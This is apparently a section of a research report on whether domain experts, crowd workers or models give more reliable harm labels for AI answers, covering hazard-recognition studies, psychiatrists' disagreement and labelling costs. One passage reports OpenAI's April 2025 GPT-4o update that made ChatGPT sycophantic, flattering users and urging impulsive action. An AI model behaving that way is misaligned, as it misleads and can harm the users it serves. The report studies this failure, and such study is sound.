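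| Reason for missing a hazard | Times chosen before training | Times chosen after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopped looking too soon | 360 | 47 |
| Paid attention to other things | 385 | 87 |
| Didn't know the task | 114 | 79 |
| Didn't know the tool or equipment | 121 | 101 |

Training almost eliminated misses caused by stopping too soon but barely affected those caused by unfamiliar tools. Stopping too soon and paying attention to other things fell from 35% of the reasons for misses to 17%, while unfamiliar tools and tasks rose from 11% to 23%. A developer could probably reduce the first kind of miss cheaply by giving generalists a better search procedure. The remaining misses depended more on knowledge of the work.

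People can be wrong about why they overlooked something, so these counts are rough. No comparison group did the exercise twice without the lesson, and the feedback may have taught students what the researchers counted as a hazard as well as how to find one. Still, the students improved by about 20 percentage points, more than the gap between students and safety professionals at the limestone mine. A developer who compares trained experts with untrained generalists may therefore overestimate how much domain knowledge contributes.

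### Written plans and team reviews

Engineering plans resemble the text that annotators read more closely than photographs do. Carter and Smith examined method statements from three UK projects in *Safety Hazard Identification on Construction Projects* (2006). A method statement describes how workers will carry out a job safely, so its author should list the hazards. The highest hazard identification rates were 89.9% on a nuclear project, 72.8% on a railway project, and 66.5% on a project that combined railway work and general construction. At most 6.7% of the statements listed every hazard they should have.

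The 6.7% figure is less serious for labelling than it sounds, because an annotator needs to find only one serious hazard to mark an answer as harmful. Even if an author catches each hazard 90% of the time, a plan with ten hazards will be complete only about a third of the time. But when an answer contains a single hazard, the label depends on noticing that one, and the plan authors, writing about their own projects, often missed between a tenth and a third of hazards.

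Chemical plants and refineries use structured team reviews to try to catch hazards that one person might miss. The best known is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team divides the design of a plant into sections, such as a pipe or a tank, and states how each should behave. It then combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow, temperature and pressure. For "no flow" in a cooling-water pipe, the team asks what could stop the water, what would happen next and whether the existing safeguards are enough.

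The team usually includes people who design, operate and maintain the plant, because each knows something the others don't. A designer knows what a valve is for, while an operator may know that it sticks in winter. The guide words especially help with omissions, because they prompt the team to consider a missing flow or alarm that nothing on the drawing would suggest. The team also gets several chances to find the same accident, because a blocked pipe may come up again when they discuss high pressure in the tank behind it.

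A HAZOP can still miss hazards. Some guide words are ambiguous, and a team can discuss the right deviation without seeing its consequences. Much also depends on the leader. When safety specialists compared HAZOPs of nominally identical processes at different sites, a hazard was as likely to appear in only one site's study as in all of them. Differences between the sites may have justified some of this variation, but it suggests that a second team would find hazards the first had missed, even when both used the same disciplined method.

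In a HAZOP, if only the operator knows about the sticking valve, the others can ask about it and the team can record the problem. In the earlier example of five annotators and one expert, what only the expert had seen was lost in the majority vote. A labelling team could have annotators discuss any answer that one of them flags, as in a HAZOP. It could also use its own guide words, such as "too much", "left out" or "wrong person", to prompt generalists to look for missing warnings and unsuitable advice.

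### Vulnerable code

In software engineering, many wrong labels come from the way researchers collect them. To train programs to detect vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit, researchers need thousands of labelled functions, the small named blocks that make up a program. Checking each function by hand would take too long, so researchers build most large datasets from projects' histories. They find a change that repaired a known vulnerability and label every function it altered as vulnerable before the repair.

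Programmers who fix a vulnerability often tidy up other code or update tests in the same change, so harmless functions get labelled vulnerable too. In *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023) checked samples from widely used datasets by hand and found that between 20% and 71% of the vulnerability labels in the real-world datasets were wrong. Devign had the lowest error rate. Security researchers had read its changes to decide which ones repaired a vulnerability, but each function still took its label from the whole change.

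Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) used stricter labelling rules to build the PrimeVul dataset, described in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*. They label a function as vulnerable only if the repair changed that function alone, or if the official description of the vulnerability singles it out. A model with an F1 of 68% on an older dataset, BigVul, scored 3% on PrimeVul. Better labels are only part of the reason for the drop, because Ding and colleagues also removed duplicates and tested models on code newer than the training data.

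The programmer who repaired a flaw usually knew which function contained it, but the datasets recorded only which functions had changed, so hiring better experts would not have solved this problem. Stricter rules also can't correct the opposite error, in which a function is labelled "safe" because nobody has found its flaw yet.

### Specialists and a model judge on the same proposals

The closest thing to a labelling study in engineering comes from materials science. Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fully-Automated Materials Discovery*, had eight specialists and a model judge score the same 20 proposals for making a material. Two language models had written the proposals based on ten published procedures. The raters scored each from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, taking an average of 23 minutes per proposal.

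The paper calls the raters domain experts, but they were mainly master's students and doctoral candidates. Their confidence varied widely between research groups, and the paper reports separate results for the three most confident raters, all master's students. The table shows agreement among raters as an intraclass correlation, and its last two columns show the correlation between the raters' consensus and GPT-4o's scores.

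| Criterion | Agreement among all eight | Agreement among the three most confident | GPT-4o and all eight | GPT-4o and the three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suitable materials | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Suitable equipment | 0.63 | 0.63 | −0.25 | 0.10 |
| Complete procedure | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Similarity to the published procedure | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Feasible in a laboratory | −0.58 | 0.70 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
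| Suitable tests of the product | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Similarity to the published results | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

GPT-4o matched the raters best on materials. On equipment, its scores had no reliable relationship with theirs. Noise among the raters can't fully explain this, because they agreed reasonably well with each other. On feasibility, the eight raters disagreed too much to have a consensus it could match. The three most confident raters did agree, but GPT-4o's scores were also unrelated to theirs.

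These correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 20 proposals. The true value for materials, estimated at 0.59, could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. The agreement figures measure the reliability of the whole panel's average score. A figure of 0.80 for a panel of eight corresponds to only about 0.33 for a single rater, so a developer who hired one of these specialists would get much less consistent scores than the panel's average.

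None of the criteria asked whether a proposal was dangerous. The equipment and feasibility criteria probably come closest, since both depend on knowing how apparatus behaves in practice, whereas a reader can often check a list of materials against the literature. Kim and colleagues present the 0.75 correlation between GPT-4o's overall scores and those of the eight raters as support for using models as automatic evaluators. However, a developer who looked only at that figure would miss the disagreement between GPT-4o and the specialists about the equipment.

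## When experts disagree, with the crowd and with each other

Most comparisons of generalists or models with experts treat the expert's label as the truth and count any disagreement with it as an error. That works well for judging whether two cleaning products give off toxic gas, but less well for judging whether an answer is harmful, because two experts can know the same facts and still give different labels.

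### Google's experts and 104 raters

In *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2023) compared an unusually large crowd with trust-and-safety experts, who typically write labelling guidelines and oversee safety tests. Both groups labelled 350 conversations of up to five turns, in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The crowd consisted of 123 US raters, recruited to balance ages and ethnic backgrounds, who judged the last reply in every conversation against 16 criteria. The researchers left out 19 raters whose work looked careless. The experts gave each conversation a single label.

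| | Experts: safe | Experts: unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority of 104 raters: safe | 46% | 30% |
| Majority of 104 raters: unsafe | 4% | 20% |

If the experts were right, the crowd flagged only 20 of every 50 unsafe conversations, a recall of 40%. When the crowd flagged a conversation, the experts agreed five times out of six. With a panel of 104, chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement, so the crowd and the experts must have applied different standards or noticed different things.

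The reasons they gave suggest that both happened. Experts cited bias about inherited attributes such as race more than twice as often as the crowd (24.6% versus 11.6%), and bias about gender or sexuality four times as often. The crowd cited harmful advice more often than the experts did. The two groups cited breaches of company policy about equally often, but for different conversations. On a kappa-like scale, agreement between the crowd and the experts was 0.13 for policy breaches and 0.31 for harmful content.

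The experts marked a cheerful chat about Fourth of July fireworks unsafe, citing its discussion of regulated goods. Knowing more about fireworks would not have led a rater to that label, because it depends on a rule about what the chatbot may discuss. It would therefore be odd to say the crowd missed a hazard.

In another conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied cheerfully that it would be there when the user returned. The experts marked the reply unsafe, as did 71% of Black raters, 70% of Latine raters, 59% of Asian raters and 44% of White raters. The reply contains no alarming words, so a reader has to connect it with the history of racist murder in the United States to recognise the hazard. This is close to a subtle hazard, but the knowledge needed to recognise it isn't professional. Wang and colleagues also describe a study by Patton and colleagues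 in which community members recognised gang-related items in Twitter images that trained social-work graduate students had missed.

These cases are striking, but across all 350 conversations the demographic groups differed only slightly in how much they agreed with the experts. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should treat gaps between crowd and expert labels as differences in expertise rather than errors by the crowd. This seems right for company policy and lived experience, but it would be a poor rule for drug interactions, where one of the two labels is wrong.

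The dataset doesn't describe the experts' backgrounds. It has only one expert label per conversation, so there is no way to tell whether another expert would have agreed. Only about 7% of the conversations concerned medical topics, so the study mostly tests whether ordinary people agree with a technology company about what its chatbot should say.

### MetaHarm's student experts

In Jo and Wojcieszak's *MetaHarm* (2025), the "domain experts" were ten students of communication and digital media. They trained on a list of six kinds of online harm and then spent four months labelling 19,422 YouTube videos that the researchers had selected as potentially harmful. Workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and the model GPT-4-Turbo labelled the same videos.

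| Who labelled | Share of videos called harmful |
| --- | --- |
| Trained students | 77.8% |
| Crowd workers (majority of three) | 65.2% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (majority of three runs) | 54.0% |

The experts again flagged the most videos, and here too the rules are part of the reason. The list counts online gameplay and clickbait titles as harmful. A paediatrician who didn't know the list might pass many such videos, while the students' training would make them more likely to flag these videos.

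The crowd's labels had almost no relationship to the students'. On a scale where 0.5 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match, the crowd scored 0.52 and GPT-4-Turbo scored 0.70. Some of the crowd's mismatch with the students was probably due to careless work. The workers' agreement with one another was low (alpha = 0.21), and they spent a median of about 44 seconds on each video.

The students were more consistent, agreeing on 88% of the harmful-or-harmless labels for videos that more than one of them had seen. But they called most videos harmful, so they would often agree by chance. If these videos had the same mix of labels as the rest, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.6. Only 11% of the videos had more than one student label, so most of the "expert" labels are one student's opinion.

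Jo and Wojcieszak offer as ground truth the 26.3% of videos that students, crowd and model all labelled harmful. But each of the three labelled most videos harmful. If they had labelled independently at the rates in the table, all three would still have chosen "harmful" for about 27% of the videos, so their unanimity adds little evidence that a video is harmful.

Neither study had doctors, chemists or engineers judge material from their own fields. The studies are evidence that people who know a set of rules flag more than people who don't, but not that experts see dangers others can't.

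### The April 2025 sycophancy episode

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before the release, the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

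Some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company trusted the data over their impressions and released the model. It later called this "the wrong call" and promised to block future releases over qualitative concerns, even when the numbers look good.

The testers were model designers who knew OpenAI's written rules for its models, not clinicians. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no one explicitly flagged it in the hands-on tests, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. So the episode is weaker evidence for expert judgement than it first seems. Testers may also have felt uneasy about many updates that turned out to be harmless, and OpenAI has not published how often that happened.

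It is better evidence about user ratings. As in the "Doctor ChatGPT" study, people who liked an answer didn't warn the developer that it might harm them. The ratings measured whether users were pleased, and a sycophantic model is good at pleasing them, so a large number of ratings can look more solid than it is when compared with a few testers' unease.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

If experts usually agreed with each other, a developer could reasonably put their judgement above the crowd's. Jafari and colleagues tested whether three certified psychiatrists would agree. The team wrote mental-health prompts that varied in severity and in how openly the user described the problem, and collected 360 answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising with the rubric and discussing their differences. Each then rated every answer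 alone on eight factors, from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written it.

| Factor | ICC for one psychiatrist | ICC for the average of three | Alpha |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
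| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

The psychiatrists agreed least on boundaries and on the two harm factors, which matter most for a safety label. They agreed most on whether the model seemed to be listening, but even there, one psychiatrist's score would be a poor guide to another's.

Jafari and colleagues measured disagreement on each topic by how far each rating lay, on average, from the mean rating of the same answer. This distance was 0.602 points for answers that might reinforce hallucinations, 0.598 for those that might support suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for those that might support self-harm, and 0.461 for answers about ADHD. They emphasise that disagreement was widest on suicide and self-harm, although the figure for hallucinations was marginally higher.

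These differences are small. If three people rate an answer 4, 4 and 5, the average distance from their mean is 0.44. If they rate it 3, 4 and 5, it is 0.67. Every topic in the study falls between these two examples. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant, but it does not mean that psychiatrists agreed about ADHD and gave opposite verdicts about suicide.

### What the interviews found

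The psychiatrists differed in a consistent direction. Across all factors, psychiatrist A's scores averaged 4.19, B's 3.76 and C's 3.64. A scored an answer higher than C in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. On boundaries, which concern how clearly the model states its limitations, A averaged 3.8 and C 2.1.

In interviews after the rating, A described first asking whether an answer could hurt someone. B cared most about whether the user would seek help, and thought a safe but cold answer could fail by making someone close the chat. C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the three held coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies.

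Boundaries are again the clearest example. C gave a high score only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Few answers did, so C gave 332 of the 360 a score of 2. A was satisfied if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. A and C disagreed about what a chatbot owes its users, and neither had misread an answer.

The evidence for three complete philosophies is weaker. The interviews took place after the ratings, and people can produce a tidy account of choices they made for other reasons. Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so the study can't show how often they would have changed their own ratings a month later, and some of what looks like principle could be ordinary inconsistency.

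The harm scores are also hard to interpret. The rubric runs from 1 for the worst to 5 for the best, which would make C's averages of 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood very favourable. But Jafari and colleagues read them as the highest estimates of harm and cite them as a sign that C was consistently strict. If the rubric's direction is right, C found the answers inadequate but very safe, which could still be a coherent position, but a different one from consistent strictness.

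A's score for boundaries made almost no difference to C's. C gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that A scored 4, but also to 92% of all answers, so the 96% figure means less than it seems to.

### Why the same gap can give a high or a low ICC

The low ICCs also depend on the answers being rated. If four capable models all write fairly good answers, those answers differ little in quality, so most of the variation in scores comes from small differences in how strict the raters are.

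In *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three specialists in chemical and biological safety scored 50 conversations for how well a model followed its rules under pressure, and 50 answers for how usable their harmful content was. They agreed far more closely than the psychiatrists did, with ICCs of 0.912 for the conversations and 0.853 for the answers. Yet one specialist was consistently stricter, averaging 51 out of 100 on the conversations while the other two averaged 62 and 63. This gap was about 12% of the scale, close to the gap of about 14% between psychiatrists A and C.

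The specialists differed almost as much in strictness, but they evidently ranked the items in much the same order, and the items probably varied more. A developer could use any of these specialists to find out which of two models is worse, but if the developer wanted to block every answer above a fixed score, the choice of specialist would change which answers were blocked.

The psychiatrists' study has other limits, most of which Jafari and colleagues acknowledge. Three US-trained psychiatrists can't represent their profession, and the prompts were invented. The raters saw only one message and one reply, whereas a clinician would know the patient's history and could ask questions. B pointed out that each rater had to imagine who was receiving the answer and might imagine someone different, so some of the disagreement may be about the imagined patient more than the text.

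Psychiatrists also sometimes disagree when they assess patients in person. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the standard diagnostic manual in which agreement between clinicians, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. They also cite a meta-analysis in which clinical judgement predicted suicide only marginally better than chance. It would therefore be surprising if psychiatrists agreed closely about the risk in a paragraph written by a chatbot.

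OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how a much larger group, more than 170 mental-health experts, helped the company improve ChatGPT's answers to people in distress. Clinicians who judged whether an answer was desirable agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. These percentages are not corrected for chance, so although they look much better than the psychiatrists' result, the two can't be compared directly. They would correspond to a kappa between 0.42 and 0.54 if half the answers were desirable, but between 0.09 and 0.28 if 80% were.

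The clinicians disagreed about roughly one answer in four. OpenAI reports that its changes led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its desired behaviour. Disagreement among clinicians is unlikely to explain a reduction that large, but some clinicians would presumably dispute part of the standard used to measure it.

### Splitting harm into narrower questions

The annotation study in *SciHazard* suggests that some disagreement comes from what annotators are asked. Three doctoral candidates scored answers to 173 high-risk queries, spending nearly an hour and a half per item. They rated how complete and workable each answer would be as instructions, how much it added to what the public can already find, and how harmful it was overall.

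| What the annotators scored | Alpha |
| --- | --- |
| How workable the answer is | 0.811 |
| How much it adds to public knowledge | 0.768 |
| Overall harmfulness | 0.568 |

The annotators had the same training and saw the same answers for all three scores, and they had already thought about the two narrower questions when they gave the overall score. A lack of knowledge therefore can't be the main reason they disagreed about harmfulness. *SciHazard* attributes the disagreement to how people weigh the parts. One annotator may worry most about a detailed answer that is not very dangerous, and another about a vague answer that concerns something catastrophic.

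Splitting the question still leaves a choice about how to weight the two parts, but the researchers make it, so annotators no longer disagree about the weights. *SciHazard* adds the two narrower scores, giving each equal weight, and multiplies the sum by a rating of how dangerous the query was. Agreement on this combined score was 0.832, the highest of all. But every annotator's score for a query is multiplied by the same danger rating, so the formula itself produces some of the extra agreement.

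That is still an improvement, because a developer who disagrees with a weight in a formula can see it, change it and recalculate. When three people each apply private weights, nobody can tell afterwards what the average represents. The exact alphas are less certain than the general pattern, since this was one study of three people. The process also included rounds of review, and if the alphas were calculated from scores given after review, discussion may have brought those scores closer together.

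Eight narrow questions, with a detailed description of every level, were not enough for the psychiatrists. Their scores for the severity and the likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.91, so they seem to have formed one general impression of risk and used it for both. The questions in *SciHazard* had an advantage because an annotator can check whether instructions are complete or whether a fact is already public, but not how likely an unknown reader is to act on a paragraph.

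### Accuracy and harm in the same answers

In one study of sports injuries, agreement among even senior experts depended heavily on the question. In *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, Gandini, Lindskog and colleagues (2026) asked five chatbots ten questions about bone stress injuries, which athletes get from repeated loading. Five specialists with at least 15 years' experience each rated the 50 answers. The researchers measured agreement with AC2, a chance-corrected statistic that works better than kappa when most ratings fall at one end of the scale.

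Specialists who read the same answers agreed closely on whether the information was accurate (0.84) but only slightly on whether it could hurt someone (0.29). If a developer had measured only agreement on accuracy, these specialists would have looked like an excellent source of safety labels.

Gandini and colleagues attribute the difference to context. The same advice about returning to running may be fine for one athlete and risky for another, and the panel included surgeons, physiotherapists and radiologists, who may worry about different things. This is plausible, but the rating scale may also have contributed. The specialists rated every quality, including harm, from 1 for "very poor" to 5 for "excellent", so a 5 for harm could be read as either very safe or very dangerous. Clearer wording might have raised the 0.29 without changing anyone's opinion.

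Experts can agree about safety when they have something definite to compare an answer with. In *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had five health professionals label 220 answers to parents' questions about vitamin D deficiency as safe or unsafe. Their kappa was 0.842, and they judged 20 of the answers unsafe by majority vote.

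Before they started rating, the professionals studied reference answers based on published guidelines. The rubric also described what made an answer unsafe, such as encouraging high doses without supervision or failing to recommend urgent care for an emergency symptom. The raters therefore knew which missing warnings to look for.

The agreement therefore reflects the preparation as much as the raters. The labels could still be wrong, since the reference answers could have omitted a danger. Vitamin D is also a favourable topic because paediatric societies have written detailed advice about it, whereas psychiatrists have few guidelines on how a chatbot should answer a message expressing hopelessness.

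### Four sources of disagreement

Annotators in these studies disagree for at least four reasons, which call for different remedies. They can make errors, through a slip or because they don't know a relevant fact. They can also lack context about the user, interpret an unclear criterion in their own way, or hold different values about which risks are acceptable.

| Source | Example | More expertise | A better rubric | Averaging |
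| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error | A rater doesn't know the safe dose | Helps | Helps if it names what to check | Removes random slips, but not shared gaps in knowledge |
| Missing context | Two psychiatrists imagine different users | Helps little | Helps if it describes the user | Blends the imagined users |
| Unclear criteria | Raters weigh parts of "harm" differently | Helps little | Helps most | Hides the problem |
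| Differing values | Must a chatbot always state that it is an AI? | Informs the choice but can't make it | Imposes one answer | Creates a compromise |

More expertise helps mainly when annotators lack knowledge. It can worsen the problem of unclear criteria, because specialists have firmer ideas than laypeople about what words such as "appropriate" mean. C had years of clinical experience and a strict view of boundaries, and a fourth psychiatrist might have disagreed with all three.

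Averaging is more attractive than it should be because it always improves the statistics. If one rater has a reliability of *r*, the average of *k* similar raters has a reliability of

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

The psychiatrists' ICC over all factors together was 0.269. By this formula, the average rating of about eight psychiatrists would reach 0.75, which is excellent by the usual guidelines. Reaching it for boundaries would take about 32 psychiatrists. But this average would only be a stable estimate of what such psychiatrists think on average. If half of them want a reminder that the user is talking to an AI and half consider it unnecessary, the average will reliably be a middling score, which gives the model no signal to include the reminder or to leave it out.

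Averaging ratings from people who imagined different users is risky for a similar reason. Suppose four raters picture a healthy adult and give a diet plan a 5, while one pictures a teenager recovering from anorexia and gives it a 1. The mean of 4.2 looks like a good answer with a little noise, even though the fifth rater identified the only user in serious danger.

A rubric can do more about disagreements over values than Jafari and colleagues allow, because annotators can apply a rule without believing in it. Jafari and colleagues argue that discussion can't resolve the dispute about boundaries, since one expert would have to abandon a clinical philosophy. But if the developer decides that every answer about suicide must include the reminder, A and C should be able to agree on whether a given answer includes it. The people who write the rule then have to weigh users who might rely too heavily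 on a chatbot against users who have no other support and might leave if it keeps disclaiming responsibility.

Psychiatrists shouldn't necessarily make that decision alone. They know more than others about what tends to happen to patients, but patients and carers have a claim to say which risks they would accept. Google's crowd was probably a better source on some of these questions than its trust-and-safety staff. Neither group's preferences affect whether a dose is toxic.

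Developers could find out which kind of disagreement they have before choosing a remedy. They could give annotators some of the same answers again a few weeks later, since people who contradict themselves are making slips. They could also add a description of the user and see whether the scores converge. Nobody in these studies did either. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their clinical approach before they start, and having people review the answers the experts disagree about most, instead of averaging the scores.

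The easiest way to find out why experts disagree may be to ask for a reason with every flag. If one doctor flags an answer because large gallstones raise the risk of cancer, the others can look it up and change their labels. If the reason is that the answer should have been warmer, they may keep disagreeing, and more medical training wouldn't change that.

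## What expert oversight costs

Experts charge more per hour than crowd workers, and an expert who gives a reason with every flag takes longer than one who only marks an answer unsafe. The time a careful judgement takes affects the bill much more than the hourly rate does, although headlines about this work concentrate on the rate.

### What annotators earn and what listings offer

The survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity found a median wage of $15 an hour in 2025, but that covers only paid time. Two-thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30% received any pay for waiting. Someone paid $15 an hour for the median 29 hours who also waited eight hours unpaid would have earned less than $12 an hour overall.

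Google's better-educated raters earned more. GlobalLogic, the firm whose raters lost the right to skip specialist prompts, hired as many as 2,000 "super raters", who had advanced degrees and included writers and teachers. A worker told WIRED that super raters hired directly by GlobalLogic got $28 to $32 an hour, while those hired through subcontractors got $18 to $22 for the same work (Goreja, 2025, *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off*). These rates don't show what a developer would pay for a pharmacist, because a degree in literature doesn't make anyone an expert on medicines.

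Advertised rates for specialists are much higher. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cites examples Bloomberg reported in October: up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. These rates are for individual openings that probably made the news because they pay so well.

AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* covers nearly 4,000 open roles that stated an hourly rate on 4 December 2026. For roles open to US residents, the median was $90 an hour for safety testing and the same for mathematics and science. The rate often depends more on the platform than on the profession. Handshake AI advertised a median of $180 for medicine and nursing, while Invisible advertised $37. Some of that gap may arise because the platforms recruit in different countries. AITraining.jobs is a job board,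 so it benefits when the work looks lucrative, and it can only count the rates platforms offer, not what workers receive.

The experts themselves may receive much less. Labelbox's *An economic report on the human expertise fueling frontier AI* puts domain experts' average earnings at $50 to $75 an hour. Labelbox took the figure from its internal benchmarks, and it too has a commercial interest because it sells expert labelling.

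| Work | Hourly pay | Kind of figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US data workers, 2025 | $15 (median) | Earned, according to workers |
| Google super raters, through subcontractors | $18–22 | Earned, according to a worker |
| Google super raters, hired directly | $28–32 | Earned, according to a worker |
| Labelbox's domain experts | $50–75 (average) | Earned, according to the vendor |
| Safety testing, open to US residents | $90 (median) | Advertised, December 2026 |
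| Mathematics and science, open to US residents | $90 (median) | Advertised, December 2026 |
| Medicine and nursing, all countries | $37–180 (platform medians) | Advertised, December 2026 |
| Law, all countries | $20–141 (platform medians) | Advertised, December 2026 |

A high hourly rate also doesn't guarantee a high income. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026), a weaker source, puts Mercor's average rate in October at $110 an hour. If both figures are right, the average contractor worked little more than an hour a day, and many presumably have another job.

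Developers pay by the hour, so irregular work is mostly a problem for the contractor. But developers also pay any markup the platform adds, which the figures in the table don't include.

### The price of a careful label

The three annotators for *SciHazard* had to understand each question, check the facts in the answer, work out which obstacles someone following it would meet, and then give several scores. This took an average of 1.47 hours per item, plus 0.62 hours for each round of review. If each annotator spent 1.47 hours, and each of two review rounds took one person 0.62 hours, an item needed

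3 × 1.47 + 2 × 0.62 = 5.65 hours.

At $85 an hour, a little under the advertised median for safety testing, that comes to about $480.

The hours are uncertain because the 1.47 hours could be the total for all three annotators, in which case an item would cost about $230. If instead all three took part in every review round, it would cost about $690. The $85 hourly rate is also an assumption. The annotators were doctoral candidates, and the Shanghai laboratory that ran the project may have paid them much less. A developer who needed doctors and paid them the highest platform median would spend around $1,000 for the same 5.65 hours.

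At an estimated $480 each, the 173 items that the experts scored would cost about $83,000 and take nearly 1,000 hours. Having experts score even one answer to each of the benchmark's 3,000 questions would cost $1.4 million. Given these costs, the team understandably had models do most of the labelling.

A generalist's label costs far less. The students who relabelled part of WildGuardMix spent a median of 57 seconds on a prompt, which comes to 24 cents at $15 an hour. Three such labels cost 71 cents, so the panel of experts is nearly 700 times as expensive. The experts' hourly pay is less than six times as high, so most of the difference comes from the time they spend, which is about 120 times as long.

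| Kind of label | Time | Hourly rate | Cost | Labels for $100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One generalist, quickly | 57 seconds | $15 | $0.24 | 421,000 |
| One expert, quickly | 57 seconds | $85 | $1.35 | 74,000 |
| One expert, carefully | 23 minutes | $85 | $33 | 3,100 |
| Three experts, with review | 5.65 hours in total | $85 | $480 | 208 |

The 23 minutes in the third row is what the materials scientists in Kim and colleagues' study took, on average, to score a proposal.

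The students decided whether a prompt was harmful, while the *SciHazard* annotators analyzed long technical answers, so their labels aren't equivalent. The second row is most relevant to a developer on a budget, because an expert who works at the students' pace costs little more than a dollar per label. A pharmacist might well spot a familiar drug interaction in a minute, if expert intuition works the way Kahneman and Klein describe, but checking an unfamiliar claim would take longer. To choose between the rows, a developer would need to know how many subtle hazards experts catch in one minute compared with twenty, which nobody seems to have measured.

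Even $480 per item may not be much of an obstacle for the largest developers. The amount Mercor pays its contractors in a day would cover more than 8,000 items at that price. The cost is a bigger obstacle for a university group that wants to check a benchmark.

### Costs other than pay

Developers can't always find the right specialist, even when they can pay for one. PYMNTS reports that experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, the platform that supplied the crowd for WildGuardTest. But expertise is narrow, as the audits of Humanity's Last Exam showed. A developer with one question about an unusual kidney disorder has to find someone who treats it, confirm that they do, and train them to use the rubric, all for perhaps half an hour of labelling.

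Some judgements also require a security clearance. Parts of nuclear science are classified, so someone who can tell whether an answer reveals too much may not be allowed to explain why. The developer then has to accept the judgement without a reason, and other annotators can't check it.

Labeling answers about suicide, abuse or violence also requires reading distressing conversations, a burden that falls mostly on the annotator. AWU-CWA and TechEquity found that only 23% of the workers they surveyed had health insurance from their employer, and described access to mental health benefits as limited or absent. Clinicians may cope better because their training covers such material, but they may also have spent the day with patients in the same situation. Shorter shifts and paid support would raise the price of each label but might also improve its quality, since exhausted annotators are more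 likely to skim.

Experts may have interests of their own in what they label. In the same survey, 52% of workers believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. An annotator who expects to lose work to a chatbot has a reason to judge its answers harshly, and one who hopes for more tasks from the platform has a reason to give the client the labels it seems to want. Safety rules can also benefit the experts' professions. If psychiatrists decide that every answer about mental health should refer the user to a psychiatrist, they may be right, but their profession would gain from the rule. Such interests can bias experts without their realizing it. The industry toxicologists who saw chemicals as relatively benign, for example, were presumably sincere.

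### xAI's switch to specialists

On 12 September 2025, xAI laid off at least 500 of the people who trained its chatbot Grok. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* puts the annotation team at 1,500 before the cut. The company was reducing its generalist "AI tutors", according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*. It cut off their access to its systems at once but said it would pay them until their contracts ended. It then announced that it would "immediately surge" its team of specialist tutors tenfold.

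Around the time of the dismissals, xAI gave its tutors tests, some of them on Google Forms. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk’s xAI Lays Off at Least 500 Staff* lists subjects such as science, coding, finance and medicine, along with red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the chatbot misbehave) and a category called "shitposters and doomscrollers". A test like this can identify people who know little about medicine, but it's a weak basis for deciding who can recognise a dangerous answer.

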